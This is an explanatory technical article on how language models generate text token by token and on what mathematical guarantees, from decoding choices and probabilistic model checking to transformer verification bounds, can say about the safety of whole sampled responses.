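# Guarantees About Sampled Text from Language Models: From Single Forward Passes to Whole Responses

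## How a language model turns single evaluations into text

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a text and returns a probability for every possible next fragment. To produce writing, software draws one fragment at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the network again. Chatbots, coding assistants and AI agents mostly write this way. Because each fragment is drawn at random, the same question can get different answers. A promise such as "the answer never contains a customer's password" therefore has to cover every text the system could produce, or at least state how likely the bad ones are.

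Researchers in neural-network verification prove mathematical statements about neural networks. A typical result concerns one run of a network: for all inputs in some range, the output meets some condition. A page of text takes hundreds of runs, and each run's input depends partly on earlier random draws, so a proof about one run establishes little about the page. Researchers have tried several ways to extend guarantees from a single run to the finished text, all of which start from the same text-generation process.

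### Tokens, scores and probabilities

The fragments are called tokens, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) define in the standard textbook *Speech and Language Processing* as words or parts of words. In English, most tokens are whole words, often with a space attached. Words in other languages are split into more tokens. In the textbook's example, the 12-word German title of one of Einstein's papers becomes 27 tokens. By the rule of thumb in *The Life of a Token* (2026), an English word takes about 1.25 tokens, so a 500-word page is about 625 tokens.

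A model has a fixed list of tokens, its vocabulary, whose size is written V. Sizes range from tens of thousands to a few hundred thousand. *Selective Disclosure Watermarking for Large Language Models* (2026) lists 32,000 tokens for Meta's Llama 2 and 201,088 for OpenAI's gpt-oss. One token, the end token, stands for no text and marks where a response stops.

One evaluation of the network on one input is a forward pass. The input is the prefix, meaning the prompt together with all the tokens generated so far. The output is one number per vocabulary entry, called a score or logit. Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything, so a function called the softmax converts them into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the sum of all the results:

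P(token i | prefix) = e^(score of i) / (e^(score of 1) + … + e^(score of V))

Jurafsky and Martin compute next-token probabilities for the prefix "So long and thanks for" with an imaginary vocabulary of four words. The scores are 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". Raising e to each score gives four numbers that add up to about 7.49. The number for "all" is 3.32, so its probability is 3.32/7.49, or about 0.44. The others get 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. These four probabilities are the next-token distribution.

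Because a power of e is always greater than zero, this formula gives every token in the vocabulary some positive probability after every prefix. If the software samples from this distribution unchanged, it can produce any text that fits within the length limit. Training therefore cannot make a bad text strictly impossible, unless the computer rounds a tiny probability down to zero.

### The loop and the product formula

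A language model generates text in a loop. The network evaluates the prefix to produce a distribution over the next token, a rule called the decoder picks one token from that distribution, and the software appends the token to the prefix. The network then evaluates the longer prefix. In the textbook's illustration, the word "the" has a probability of 0.33 at one step and 0.77 at the next, when the prefix is "So long and thanks for all". The loop ends when the decoder picks the end token or the text reaches a length limit.

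The growing text is the main thing carried from one generation step to the next. Anything else from an earlier step, such as the random numbers behind a choice, is lost unless the system stores it separately, and the loop never goes back to change a token. *Limitations on Autoregressive Token Generation via Sequential Sampling* (Arnon, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised version of this loop in which every step can reread the whole prefix. It gives an example where these limits matter, which is writing down a large number followed by its prime factors. A program free to work in any order can pick the primes first and multiply them, but a generator that must write left to right with no private memory has to produce the number first and then factor it, which nobody knows how to do efficiently on an ordinary computer.

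The probability of a whole text follows from the loop by multiplication. To produce the tokens t₁, t₂, …, tₙ after a prompt p, the decoder must draw t₁ after p, then t₂ after p and t₁, and so on to the end:

P(t₁ t₂ … tₙ | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p t₁ … tₙ₋₁)

This is the chain rule of probability. It is exact and does not assume that tokens are independent, since each factor depends on everything before it. Arnon and colleagues point out that one can split any distribution over texts this way. A language model is special only in that its network computes each factor directly, in one forward pass.

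*BEAVER* (Wadhwa, Suresh and colleagues, 2025), a system for proving bounds on what a language model will output, starts from the same formula and counts a text that reaches the length limit as finished. With that convention, the probabilities of all complete responses add up to exactly 1. Any single long response has a tiny probability. If every token of a 1,000-token answer had probability 0.9, the whole answer would have a probability of about 10^−46. Useful claims about sampled text therefore mostly concern large sets of responses.

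### Choosing the next token

The simplest decoder is greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable token. It uses no randomness, so the same model and prompt give the same text every time. Greedy decoding can miss the most probable text because a very likely continuation may follow a less likely first token, as *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of decoding methods, explains.

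Random sampling draws each token with the probability the network assigned to it. Most practical decoders reshape the distribution first. Temperature sampling divides every score by a number τ before the softmax. A τ below 1 sharpens the distribution and a τ above 1 flattens it. In the four-word example, the probability of "all" rises from 0.44 to 0.59 at τ = 0.5 and to 0.95 at τ = 0.1, and falls to 0.27 at τ = 10. As τ approaches 0, sampling turns into greedy decoding. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of all others to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to 1. Top-p sampling, also called nucleus sampling, does the same with a set of varying size. *MAUVE Scores for Generative Models* (2022) defines this set as the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

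The product formula still holds after all of these changes, provided its factors are the probabilities after reshaping. But its values may change a great deal, so a guarantee about a model's text applies to one decoder at one setting. For example, Wadhwa and colleagues use the unmodified distribution, which corresponds to sampling at temperature 1.

Textbooks and surveys disagree about how often people use greedy decoding. Jurafsky and Martin write that in practice it is not used for large language models because its text is generic and repetitive. Wang and colleagues describe it as still widespread and give Google's report on its Gemini models as an example. Some commercial services no longer offer the choice. According to the Amazon Web Services documentation page *Claude Fable 5*, users of that Anthropic model must leave the temperature at 1.0, cannot set top-p below 0.99, and cannot use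 top-k, so they sample from something very close to the model's raw distribution.

### What a neural-network verifier does

A verifier is a program that takes a network, an input region and an output condition, and tries to prove that every input in the region gives an output that meets the condition. Testing inputs one by one cannot prove this, because the region usually contains infinitely many points, such as all images that differ from a given photograph by at most some small amount per pixel. A classic example is ACAS Xu, a set of small networks for avoiding collisions between aircraft. Each network takes five numbers as input, and a property might require that it never give a certain piece of advice when those numbers are within certain ranges.

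*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the rules of the field's yearly competition. Each tool receives a network, a property and a time limit. It can return a proof that the property holds or a counterexample, which is a specific input in the region whose output breaks the condition. Otherwise it returns "unknown" or runs out of time. A correct proof or a valid counterexample earns 10 points, "unknown" earns nothing, and a wrong answer loses 150. When two tools disagree, the organisers run the network on the alleged counterexample to check the output.

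A result of "unknown" doesn't indicate whether the property is true. The minimal entry SuperSimple shows why. It first searches for a counterexample. If it finds none, it calculates bounds on the network's outputs that hold for every input in the region. These bounds are correct but usually looser than the true range of outputs. If they are tight enough to imply the property, the tool reports a proof. Otherwise it reports "unknown", though the property may still be true.

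Nothing in this description involves chance. The 2026 version of the competition's property language does allow several networks in one property, which is a step towards reasoning about more than one evaluation at a time. But Wadhwa and colleagues observe that existing verifiers deal with deterministic relations between input and output, and cannot handle random choice, repeated evaluation and decoding rules in combination. (The networks in the competition are also far smaller than today's language models, a separate difficulty.)

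### A model with four texts

An example small enough for hand arithmetic shows what gets lost between the single evaluation and the text. Take a model whose responses always have two tokens. The first token is A with probability 0.9 or B with probability 0.1. After A comes X with probability 0.01 or Y with probability 0.99. After B comes X with probability 0.8 or Y with probability 0.2. Then the text ends. The product formula gives the four possible responses:

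- AX: 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009
- AY: 0.9 × 0.99 = 0.891
- BX: 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08
- BY: 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.02

Suppose that BX is unsafe and the other three responses are harmless. Greedy decoding always takes A, then Y, and produces AY, so tests that use it will never reveal the unsafe response. Under random sampling, BX appears in 8% of responses on average, and a user who asks ten times has a 57% chance of getting it at least once.

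Other decoders give different answers. Dividing the scores by τ has the same effect as raising each probability to the power 1/τ and rescaling, so the numbers above are enough to work out the whole table.

| Text | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.5 | Temperature 2 | Top-p, p = 0.95 | Top-p, p = 0.9, or greedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AX | 0.009 | 0.0001 | 0.068 | 0 | 0 |
| AY | 0.891 | 0.9877 | 0.682 | 0.9 | 1 |
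| BX (unsafe) | 0.08 | 0.0115 | 0.167 | 0.08 | 0 |
| BY | 0.02 | 0.0007 | 0.083 | 0.02 | 0 |

With top-p sampling at p = 0.9, token A alone reaches the threshold, so the decoder discards B and the unsafe text becomes impossible. At p = 0.95, the decoder needs both A and B to reach the threshold, so the unsafe text keeps its full 8% probability. The network is the same in both cases, and so is every fact one could prove about its forward passes.

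Real models show the same gap between greedy output and the full distribution. *Probabilistic Model Checking of Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Spieker, Gross and Gotlieb, 2026) examines a small transformer that plans the manufacturing steps for a machine part. A version trained on 15% of the data reached 100% accuracy on the test set, yet it put over 9% of its probability on plans that greedy decoding never selects. Many of those plans may be good, since a part can usually be made in more than one way. A weaker version, trained on 1% of the data, gave a probability of about 0.35% to a clearly bad plan for one part, which starts with a finishing operation before the part has its basic shape. Greedy decoding never produces that plan.

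### The inputs nobody chose

A verifier needs its input region in advance. In the four-text model, the network runs on the empty prefix, A and B. Verifying it only along the greedy path, at the empty prefix and at A, finds no problem, because the harmless token is the most likely one at both. The danger is at B, which becomes an input only if the first sampled token is B. In this model, one can check all three prefixes.

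A response of T tokens takes T evaluations of the model, so the computation needed to write one text grows in proportion to its length, according to the formula in *Exploring the Power of Diffusion Large Language Models for Software Engineering* (2025). Speculative decoding shortens the wait by drafting several tokens with little computation and having the large model check them in parallel, but each token still has its own prefix and its own distribution. Only the first of the T inputs comes from the user alone. Each later input also includes the tokens sampled so far, so another run of the same prompt can produce different inputs.

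The number of possible responses grows exponentially with length, up to V^T for T tokens and a vocabulary of size V. With the 201,088 tokens of gpt-oss, three tokens allow about 8 × 10^15 texts, and a thousand tokens allow about 10^5303. Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic released in September 2026, can return up to 128,000 tokens in one response, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* overview page. No verifier can check so many texts one by one, and under plain sampling each of them has a probability above zero.

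## What it means to specify a property of generated text

The four-text model gives a safe answer under greedy decoding, but 8% of its sampled answers are unsafe. Both results are true because they concern different properties, so a guarantee has to specify which property it covers.

A specification also has to name a prompt (or a source of prompts), a decoder with its settings, and a checker, the fixed procedure that accepts or rejects a response. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) allow the checker to be a list of forbidden words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. The guarantee covers only what the checker rejects. If a classifier misses an insult in slang, a proof that relies on the classifier does not rule out that insult.

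### Five claims about one model

Most guarantees about generated text take one of five forms. In the first four rows of the table, x is one prompt, D is one decoder, and P(y) is the probability that D responds to x with y.

| Claim | Written out | Four-text model, temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|
| The greedy response is acceptable | The checker accepts the one text that greedy decoding produces after x | True: the text is AY |
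| No possible response is unacceptable | The checker accepts every y with P(y) > 0 | False: BX has probability 0.08 |
| Unacceptable responses are rare | The P(y) of all rejected responses add up to at most ε | True for ε = 0.1, false for ε = 0.05 |
| The distribution stays close to a reference | For every set of responses, D and the reference model give probabilities that differ by at most δ | Depends on the reference |
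| The property holds for most prompts | At least a share c of the prompts from a stated source satisfy one of the claims above | Needs more than one prompt |

For the closeness claim, suppose the reference is a more cautious model that starts with B only 1% of the time and otherwise behaves identically. It produces BX with probability 0.008. The two models' probabilities differ most on the set of responses that start with B, which has probability 0.1 under the original model and 0.01 under the reference, so the closeness claim holds for δ = 0.09. The original model's unsafe rate is therefore at most 0.8% + 9% = 9.8%, and its actual rate is 8%. This bound requires knowing the reference's unsafe rate.

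To illustrate the claim about most prompts, suppose a model behaves like the cautious model on 95% of requests and like the original on the other 5%. Then "at most 1% of responses are unsafe" is true for 95% of requests. The unsafe rate is 8% for the other 5%, and the average over all requests is 1.16%. A bound on the average and a bound for every prompt are different guarantees, even if both use the same ε.

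The greedy claim implies little about the others. A model that writes a single token might give probability 0.1 to one safe token and 0.01 to each of 90 unsafe ones. Greedy decoding would always return the safe token, but 90% of samples would be unsafe. The manufacturing planner of Spieker and colleagues shows a milder version of this gap. When it was trained on 10% of the data, its greedy plan was correct for 99.7% of test parts, but the researchers could prove for only about 25% of the parts that sampling gives a correctly ordered plan with probability at least 0.9.

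### Why "never" is false without a filter

The second claim in the table does not hold for any model that samples from an unmodified softmax, provided the checker rejects at least one text within the length limit. The softmax gives every token a positive probability, so every finite text has a positive probability whatever the prompt, as Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2020) remark in *Consistency of a Recurrent Language Model With Respect to Incomplete Decoding*.

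This probability can be extremely small. If the lowest score after any prefix is at most 30 below the highest, then each token has a probability of at least e^−30/V. With a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens, that is about 5 × 10^−19, so a particular ten-token password has a probability of at least about 10^−184. "Never" is therefore mathematically false, but nobody would ever see an event that rare. The third claim, about the total probability of all responses that leak the password in any wording, is the one that matters in practice.

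In practice, computers round probabilities. The usual 32-bit number format has no positive values below about 1.4 × 10^−45, so a token whose score is more than about 104 below the top score gets a probability of exactly zero. This zero comes from the number format, so a different format may give a different result.

Truncating decoders can make "never" true, as top-p sampling at 0.9 does for BX in the four-text model. For a real model, one would have to show that the decoder drops the dangerous token after every prefix it can reach. (A mask, a list of the tokens that the decoder may use at each step, can enforce this directly.)

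### Does greedy decoding remove the problem?

For a fixed list of prompts on a fixed machine, greedy decoding avoids the difficulties that sampling creates. Each prompt has one response, so checking that single text settles the first three claims. A company that only needs to fill in a thousand known forms could check all thousand results.

Greedy decoding can still produce different texts from the same prompt. Servers process requests from many users in batches, and the batch affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Because computers round after each addition, a different order can change the last digit of a score. When the top two scores are nearly equal, this can change which token is chosen, as *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains. Every later token then follows a different prefix.

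*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) ran one prompt through the open model Qwen3-8B with greedy decoding, alone and in four kinds of batch. In a batch of eight identical prompts, from token 58 onward, the text differed from the text produced alone. The other three batches produced no difference. Because the experiment used only one prompt, it shows that such changes can happen, but not how often. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from the AI company Thinking Machines, reports that commercial services also give varying answers at temperature 0. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that more precise 32-bit arithmetic nearly eliminated variation across 12 combinations of chip type, chip count and batch size.

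Greedy decoding can also make the text worse. In *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?*, Pipis, Garg and colleagues (2025) gave competition mathematics problems to open reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering. They counted a response as looping if some run of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. With greedy decoding, OpenThinker3-1.5B looped in 30% of its responses, compared with 4% for its larger teacher model. Most providers therefore recommend a higher temperature.

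Even with perfect arithmetic and no loops, greedy decoding would only limit the model to one response per prompt. A reworded request is a new prompt with its own greedy response, and the number of possible prompts grows exponentially with length, just as the number of possible responses does.

### Prefixes as states

Computer scientists commonly use Markov chains to state claims about systems that change at random. A Markov chain is a set of states with probabilities for moving from one to another, where the next move depends only on the current state. Text generation fits this definition if each state is the whole prefix, because the next token depends only on the text written so far.

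The four-text model becomes a chain with seven states: the empty text, A, B, AX, AY, BX and BY. Every move makes the text longer, so the chain never revisits a state, and we can compute probabilities in a single pass from the finished texts back to the empty text. To find the risk of an unsafe text, we give BX, the unsafe one, the value 1 and the other finished texts 0. The value at B is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8, and the value at A is 0. The value at the empty text is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

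Probabilistic computation tree logic, or PCTL, is a language for stating properties of such chains. The checker attaches labels such as "unsafe" to states, and formulas combine the labels with probabilities. Three examples show how to read them:

- P≤0.01 [F unsafe]: "with probability at most 1%, generation eventually reaches an unsafe state." The four-text model violates this, since the probability is 8%. Replacing the bound with a question mark, as in P=? [F unsafe], asks for the number itself.
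- P≥0.99 [¬dose U warning]: "with probability at least 99%, the text contains no dose until it contains a warning." The U stands for "until", and the formula requires the warning to appear.
- P≤0.01 [F P≥0.5 [F unsafe]]: "with probability at most 1%, generation reaches a point from which an unsafe text is at least as likely as not." In the four-text model B is such a point, and the chain reaches it 10% of the time.

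The last formula puts one probability inside another, so it can describe danger partway through the text as well as the final result. Another operator, G, means "at every state from now on". *Bounded PCTL Model Checking of Large Language Model Outputs* (Gross, Spieker and Gotlieb, 2025) applied such formulas to real language models. One query was for the probability that, five tokens after the opening words of the novel *Lolita*, the text scores above 90 for similarity to the original.

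### Order, timing and counts

Many practical questions concern when a token appears or which of two tokens comes first. *Predictive Querying for Autoregressive Neural Sequence Models* (Boyd, Showalter et al., 2022) sorts these questions into five types. Each question corresponds to a set of continuations, and the answer is the total probability of that set. The table gives the order of magnitude of the computation needed for an exact answer, where V is the vocabulary size and K is the number of steps.

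| Question | Evaluations for an exact answer |
|---|---|
| Which token comes next? | 1 |
| Which token comes K steps from now? | V^(K−1) |
| Does token a appear for the first time at step K? | (V−1)^(K−1) |
| Does a appear before b? | (V−2)^K, for a lower bound that looks K steps ahead |
| Does a appear exactly n times in the next K steps? | (number of ways to place n items in K positions) × (V−1)^(K−n) |

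The third row follows from counting the possible beginnings. For a to appear first at step K, each of the K − 1 earlier tokens can be anything except a, and the model has to evaluate every such beginning. GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so a first appearance at the third step already takes about 2.5 billion evaluations.

The property "a before b" has the same form as the "until" formula about doses and warnings. In the four-text model, X comes before Y in AX and BX, so the probability is 0.009 + 0.08 = 0.089. In a long text, the first K steps might contain neither token. Stopping the calculation at step K omits texts in which a appears before b but only after step K, so the result is a lower bound on the probability.

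The computation grows so fast because a transformer can respond differently to every history, which makes each prefix a separate state. In a simple Markov chain whose next token depends only on the last one, by contrast, all texts that end in the same token share a state, and Boyd and colleagues put the work at about K × V². Writing generation as a Markov chain makes properties precise but not easy to compute.

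### Violations that last and verdicts that wait

Researchers call a requirement a safety property if no later text can undo a violation. A ban on revealing a customer's password is one example, because nothing written later can remove the password from the response. Nazeri and colleagues define a safety property through the set of harmful texts, requiring that if a text is in the set, every longer text that begins with it is too. *PrefixGuard* (2026), a study of warning systems for AI agents, uses the equivalent idea of a bad prefix. Once a run produces a bad prefix, the monitor enters a state called "bad" and never leaves it.

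Because every continuation of a bad prefix is also bad, a monitor can stop generation at the first bad prefix, and a proof doesn't have to cover anything after it. The probabilities of all continuations of a prefix add up to the probability of the prefix. If a bad prefix has probability 0.003, its continuations contribute exactly 0.003 to the total risk, however many there are.

Other requirements can be unmet partway through a text and still be satisfied by the end. A half-written program with an open bracket does not compile, but a later token may close the bracket. A required citation may not appear until the last line. A closing bracket that matches nothing, however, is a permanent error, and under a length limit, an open bracket also becomes one when too few tokens remain to close it. *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models* (2026) describes small programs that check whether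 a prefix has already gone wrong or probably will. Only the first result identifies a bad prefix, since text that will probably go wrong may still turn out correct.

Retractions are harder to classify. Suppose a model writes a wrong dose and corrects it two sentences later. A checker may accept the finished answer even though it would have rejected the answer before the correction. The condition of Nazeri and colleagues then fails, and so does any proof that stopped at the first rejected prefix. Counting a response as harmful whenever the checker rejects any of its prefixes restores the condition. This requirement is stricter, but it is sensible for a chatbot that shows its text as it writes, since the user may act on the wrong dose before the correction arrives.

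### Properties no single response shows

If a model asked to toss a coin answers "heads" 90% of the time, each answer is acceptable and the model is still unfair. Bias between names works the same way. A model might recommend Emily for promotion in 80% of its reference letters and Jamal in 60%, with identical records for both. No single letter shows the difference, because the property compares two distributions:

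|P(recommends, after the prompt with Emily) − P(recommends, after the prompt with Jamal)| ≤ δ

Deciding this requires computing or estimating two probabilities and comparing them. A checker that reads one response at a time cannot do that, and neither can a single PCTL formula about one chain, since each prompt has its own chain. Gross and colleagues made such a comparison for near-synonyms by replacing "player" in the opening "The player won because". "Athlete" and "champ" gave a much higher probability of male-leaning text than "contestant" and "jock". Their calculation covered only the most likely tokens over three steps, so it compares only the openings of texts.

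### Whether the text ends

All these definitions assume that generation stops. If it has a nonzero chance of running forever, the probabilities of all finished texts sum to less than one. A proof that the model gives an unacceptable response with probability at most 10% would then not show that it gives an acceptable one with probability at least 90%, because some runs might never produce a response. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen et al., 2022) calls a model tight if its generation ends with probability one.

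A positive chance of ending at every step does not ensure that generation ends with probability one. In one of their examples, the probability of the end token at step t is 1/(e^t + 1), counting from t = 0. It falls from one half to 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05, so fast that only about 70% of runs ever end. In another example the probability is 1/(t + 1), counting from t = 1, which falls more slowly. The chance of still running after n steps is then 1/(n + 1), which goes to zero, so a run ends with probability one. For this to happen in general, the end probabilities must add up to infinity, unless some step ends every remaining run.

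Du and colleagues prove that every transformer with a fixed number of layers and a softmax output is tight. The vocabulary is finite, so the vectors that enter the first layer are bounded. Each layer keeps its output bounded however long the text is, so the scores are bounded too. The softmax then gives the end token at least some constant probability c after every prefix, and the chance that generation is still running after n tokens is at most (1 − c)^n. But c may be tiny, and if it is 10^−9, the bound is only useful after billions of tokens.

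The proof requires every token to keep a positive probability, and many decoders break this condition. Welleck and colleagues construct a network that ends with probability one under plain sampling but always ranks the end token last, so any decoder that drops the lowest-ranked token never stops. The problem also occurs in practice. When they fine-tuned a small GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and had it continue passages greedily, 37.9% of the continuations reached the 500-token limit. For top-k and top-p sampling, they propose always keeping the end token among the candidates, which restores the guarantee for any model whose end probability stays above a positive constant.

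Deployed systems stop generating text at a length limit. Cutting a text short cannot create a bad prefix, so the limit can only reduce the probability of a leaked password. But it can leave a bracket open or a citation missing, and so make an end-of-text violation more likely. A specification therefore has to state how the checker treats texts that reach the limit. Spieker and colleagues give these texts their own label, distinct from finished and invalid texts.

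## What a proof about one forward pass establishes

A forward pass is deterministic, but its output determines a list of probabilities, so a verifier can prove facts about those probabilities. For example, it might prove that the model gives a certain token a probability of at most 4% for every input in some region. This local property limits the chance of sampling that token in a single draw.

### From scores to probabilities

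The proof takes two steps. The verifier first finds a lower bound l and an upper bound u on each token's score, valid for every input in the region. The softmax formula then turns these intervals into bounds on the probability of a token t:

P(t) ≤ e^(u_t) / (e^(u_t) + sum of e^(l_j) over all other tokens j)

P(t) ≥ e^(l_t) / (e^(l_t) + sum of e^(u_j) over all other tokens j)

A token's probability rises with its own score and falls when any other score rises. It is highest when the token's own score is at the top of its interval and all the others are at the bottom, and lowest in the opposite case. Ataei (2026), in *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention*, proves that the probability covers exactly the range between these two extremes if each score can take any value in its interval independently of the others.

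With a vocabulary of three tokens, the calculation fits in a small table.

| Token | Score between | Probability between |
|---|---|---|
| First | −2 and −1 | 0.006 and 0.042 |
| Second | 2 and 3 | 0.705 and 0.947 |
| Third | 0 and 1 | 0.047 and 0.265 |

The first token's probability is at most e^−1 / (e^−1 + e^2 + e^0) = 0.368/8.757, or about 0.042. To bound the combined probability of several unsafe tokens, one sets their scores to their upper limits and all other scores to their lower limits. If the first and third tokens are unsafe, their combined probability is at most 0.295, slightly less than the sum of their separate bounds.

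Every interval in the table is one unit wide. Ataei shows that if the widest interval has width Δ, no probability differs by more than a factor of e^Δ from its value at the midpoints of the intervals. At width 1 this factor is 2.7, at width 5 it is 148, and at width 10 it is about 22,000. At that width, the upper bound for a token whose probability is one in a million at the midpoints can be as high as 2.2%.

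Separate intervals also lose information about how the scores vary together. Suppose that changing the input can only raise all three scores by the same amount, between 0 and 1. The intervals are then those in the table, but the first token's probability is 0.016 for every input, because adding a constant to all scores leaves the softmax unchanged. A verifier can avoid this loss by bounding the differences between scores. If the score of each other token j always exceeds that of t by at least m_j, then P(t) ≤ 1 / (1 + sum of e^(m_j)). Here the differences are always 4 and 2, so the bound equals the exact probability, 0.016.

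### Why attention is hard to bound

The difficult step is finding tight bounds on the scores. Many verifiers push the whole input region through the network layer by layer. *CORA*, the tool that *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses, represents the region as a zonotope, which is a centre point plus a set of directions in which the input may move by limited amounts. A linear layer turns one zonotope into another without error. At a nonlinear step, the tool substitutes a linear approximation and adds an interval for the error, which can add outputs that no real input produces. Exact verification is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case in reasonable time, and tools for larger networks use loose bounds.

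Language models are transformers, whose central operation is attention. For each position in the text, an attention head computes a vector called a query, along with a key and a value for each position it can attend to. It multiplies the query by each key to get attention scores, turns these into weights with a softmax, and outputs the weighted average of the values. This combines two awkward operations, a product of two varying quantities and a softmax in which every weight depends on every score.

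A verifier can compute looser bounds on a product than necessary if it ignores how the factors are related. For example, if x lies between −1 and 1, then x times x lies between 0 and 1, but a verifier that treats the two factors as unrelated gets −1 to 1. In attention, the query and the key often depend on the same input, so the bounds can be loose for the same reason at each pair of positions.

Researchers disagree about which operation is to blame. Rezazadeh and Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, blame the softmax. Given an interval for each attention score and a fixed number for each position, they find the lowest possible softmax-weighted average of those numbers. The lowest average can be reached with every score at one end of its interval, which leaves 2^K combinations for K positions. Sorting the positions by their numbers reduces these to K + 1. Positions with low numbers get their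 highest scores and the others get their lowest, so only the dividing point remains to be found. Rezazadeh and Davoodi also prove that no method that uses only the intervals can give a tighter bound. The bounds on token probabilities above are the special case in which one token's number is 1 and all others are 0.

Ataei attributes the difficulty to the product of query and key instead. If the query is fixed, an algorithm can find a head's exact worst case quickly. If a query and a key can both vary within boxes, the problem is NP-hard even with just two tokens. Unless P = NP, no fast method can even approximate the worst case to within 1/200 of the output's range on every head whose attention score can vary over a range of between 1.12 and 2.

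The two results are compatible. Older verifiers lost a lot of precision at the softmax step, and that loss is now avoidable. But even an exact softmax step takes its input intervals from the product, and Ataei's theorems rule out a method that bounds the product both quickly and tightly in every case.

Bounding operations one at a time adds more slack. The worst input for one operation is usually not the worst for the next, but the final bound adds both worst cases. Ataei measured this on blocks of the 2019 model GPT-2, for the part of a block's effect that a linear approximation misses. The theory predicted a median overestimate by a factor of 140. At the smaller region sizes, bounds from CROWN, a standard verification method based on linear approximations, were 1.3 to 2.3 times looser than predicted.

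### What current verifiers can handle

Verification of transformers began with small models. In 2020, Shi and colleagues designed linear bounds for the parts of a transformer, and later methods build on that framework, according to *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement* (2026). *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) adapted zonotopes to the task. The same year, Berrada and colleagues extended verification to Bayesian networks, whose weights are random. More recently, *Parameterized Abstract Interpretation for Transformer Verification* (Huang, Wei and colleagues) proposed adjustable linear bounds for the query–key product.

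The largest language model in this section's evidence is the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 attention heads each. Ataei bounds its heads one at a time, and *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) covers the whole network. The 2026 verification competition, which Ladner and colleagues describe, used much smaller transformers that classify images.

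| Work | Network | Input region | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ladner and colleagues | Image classifiers with 2 or 3 transformer layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters | Every pixel may change by up to 1/255 | The overall winner, α,β-CROWN, proved 123 of 200 properties, with 100 seconds for each |
| Rezazadeh and Davoodi | Attention model that tells two handwritten digits apart, from 16 image patches | Every pixel may change by up to 0.03 | Proofs for 77.8% of correctly classified images, against 20.3% with CROWN |
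| Ataei | One GPT-2 attention head | Every token's vector may move by up to 1% of its length | Median overestimate of 13.5% of the output's range; median time from 22 seconds for 5 tokens to 382 seconds for 13 |
| *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* | All of GPT-2 | A neighbourhood of one input | Proofs that the most likely next token stays the most likely |

In the competition, a tool called ACT proved all 200 transformer properties. But the benchmark's designers had removed most cases with a known counterexample, and they warn that it may therefore fail to catch tools that report false proofs. On other benchmarks, ACT gave ten answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample.

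The difficulty doesn't depend only on the number of parameters. In the same competition, α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of an image network with 138 million parameters and no attention, although some of them allowed only a single pixel to change. The number of possible outputs also matters. When Rezazadeh and Davoodi moved from two digits to all ten, with the same pixel changes of 0.03, the share of images with a proof fell from 77.8% to 1.2%. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. None of the competition benchmarks that Ladner and colleagues describe involves next-token probabilities.

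*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* splits GPT-2's 50,257 tokens into two groups. It tracks the scores of the top 20 tokens closely and uses a bound that takes less computation for the rest. Each score is the dot product of the network's final internal vector and a fixed vector for that token, so the score can change by at most the length of the fixed vector times the distance the internal vector moves. The method then proves that the original top token stays ahead of all the others.

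A proof that one token has the highest score establishes which token greedy decoding picks, but it may guarantee little about sampling. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, if the top score exceeds every other score by at least γ, the top token's probability is at least 1 / (1 + 50,256 × e^−γ). A lead of 5 therefore guarantees a probability of only 0.3%, and guaranteeing 99% takes a lead of about 15.4. If a verifier proves only that the lead is positive, the guaranteed probability is just 1/50,257.

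Tight bounds also take far longer to compute than loose ones. CROWN takes 0.01 to 0.02 seconds per GPT-2 head. But when Ataei let every token's vector move by 1%, CROWN's median overestimate for the fifth token was more than twice the range that the output could cover, compared with about a tenth of that range for the new method. Memory is another limit, because standard tools keep the network's weights and the coefficients of its linear approximations on a single chip. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) adapts methods from large-scale model training to spread them over several chips.

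Numerical errors can invalidate a proof's bound. In 230 of 60,154 cases in a preliminary run of Ataei's experiments, the optimisation software returned a supposed upper bound that was below a value the head could reach. Ataei's final method adds a correction that keeps the bound valid even when the software's answer is slightly wrong.

### From a local proof to a safe text

Suppose a verifier has proved that the unsafe tokens on some list have a combined probability of at most 0.1% for every input in a region. It is tempting to conclude that each step of a response carries at most a 0.1% risk. That conclusion needs three further premises:

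- The region contains every prefix that generation can reach.
- A response is bad only if it contains a token from the list.
- The function that the verifier analysed includes the decoder.

Coverage of the prefixes is the hardest to obtain. A typical region is a small ball around the vectors of one prompt. If the prompt has 20 tokens, the input after one step has 21, so it lies outside the ball whatever the new token is. To cover the longer input, the region would have to allow every possible token in the last position. The vectors of different tokens usually lie much further apart than the 1% in Ataei's experiments. The region would also contain all the points between them, which correspond to no text.

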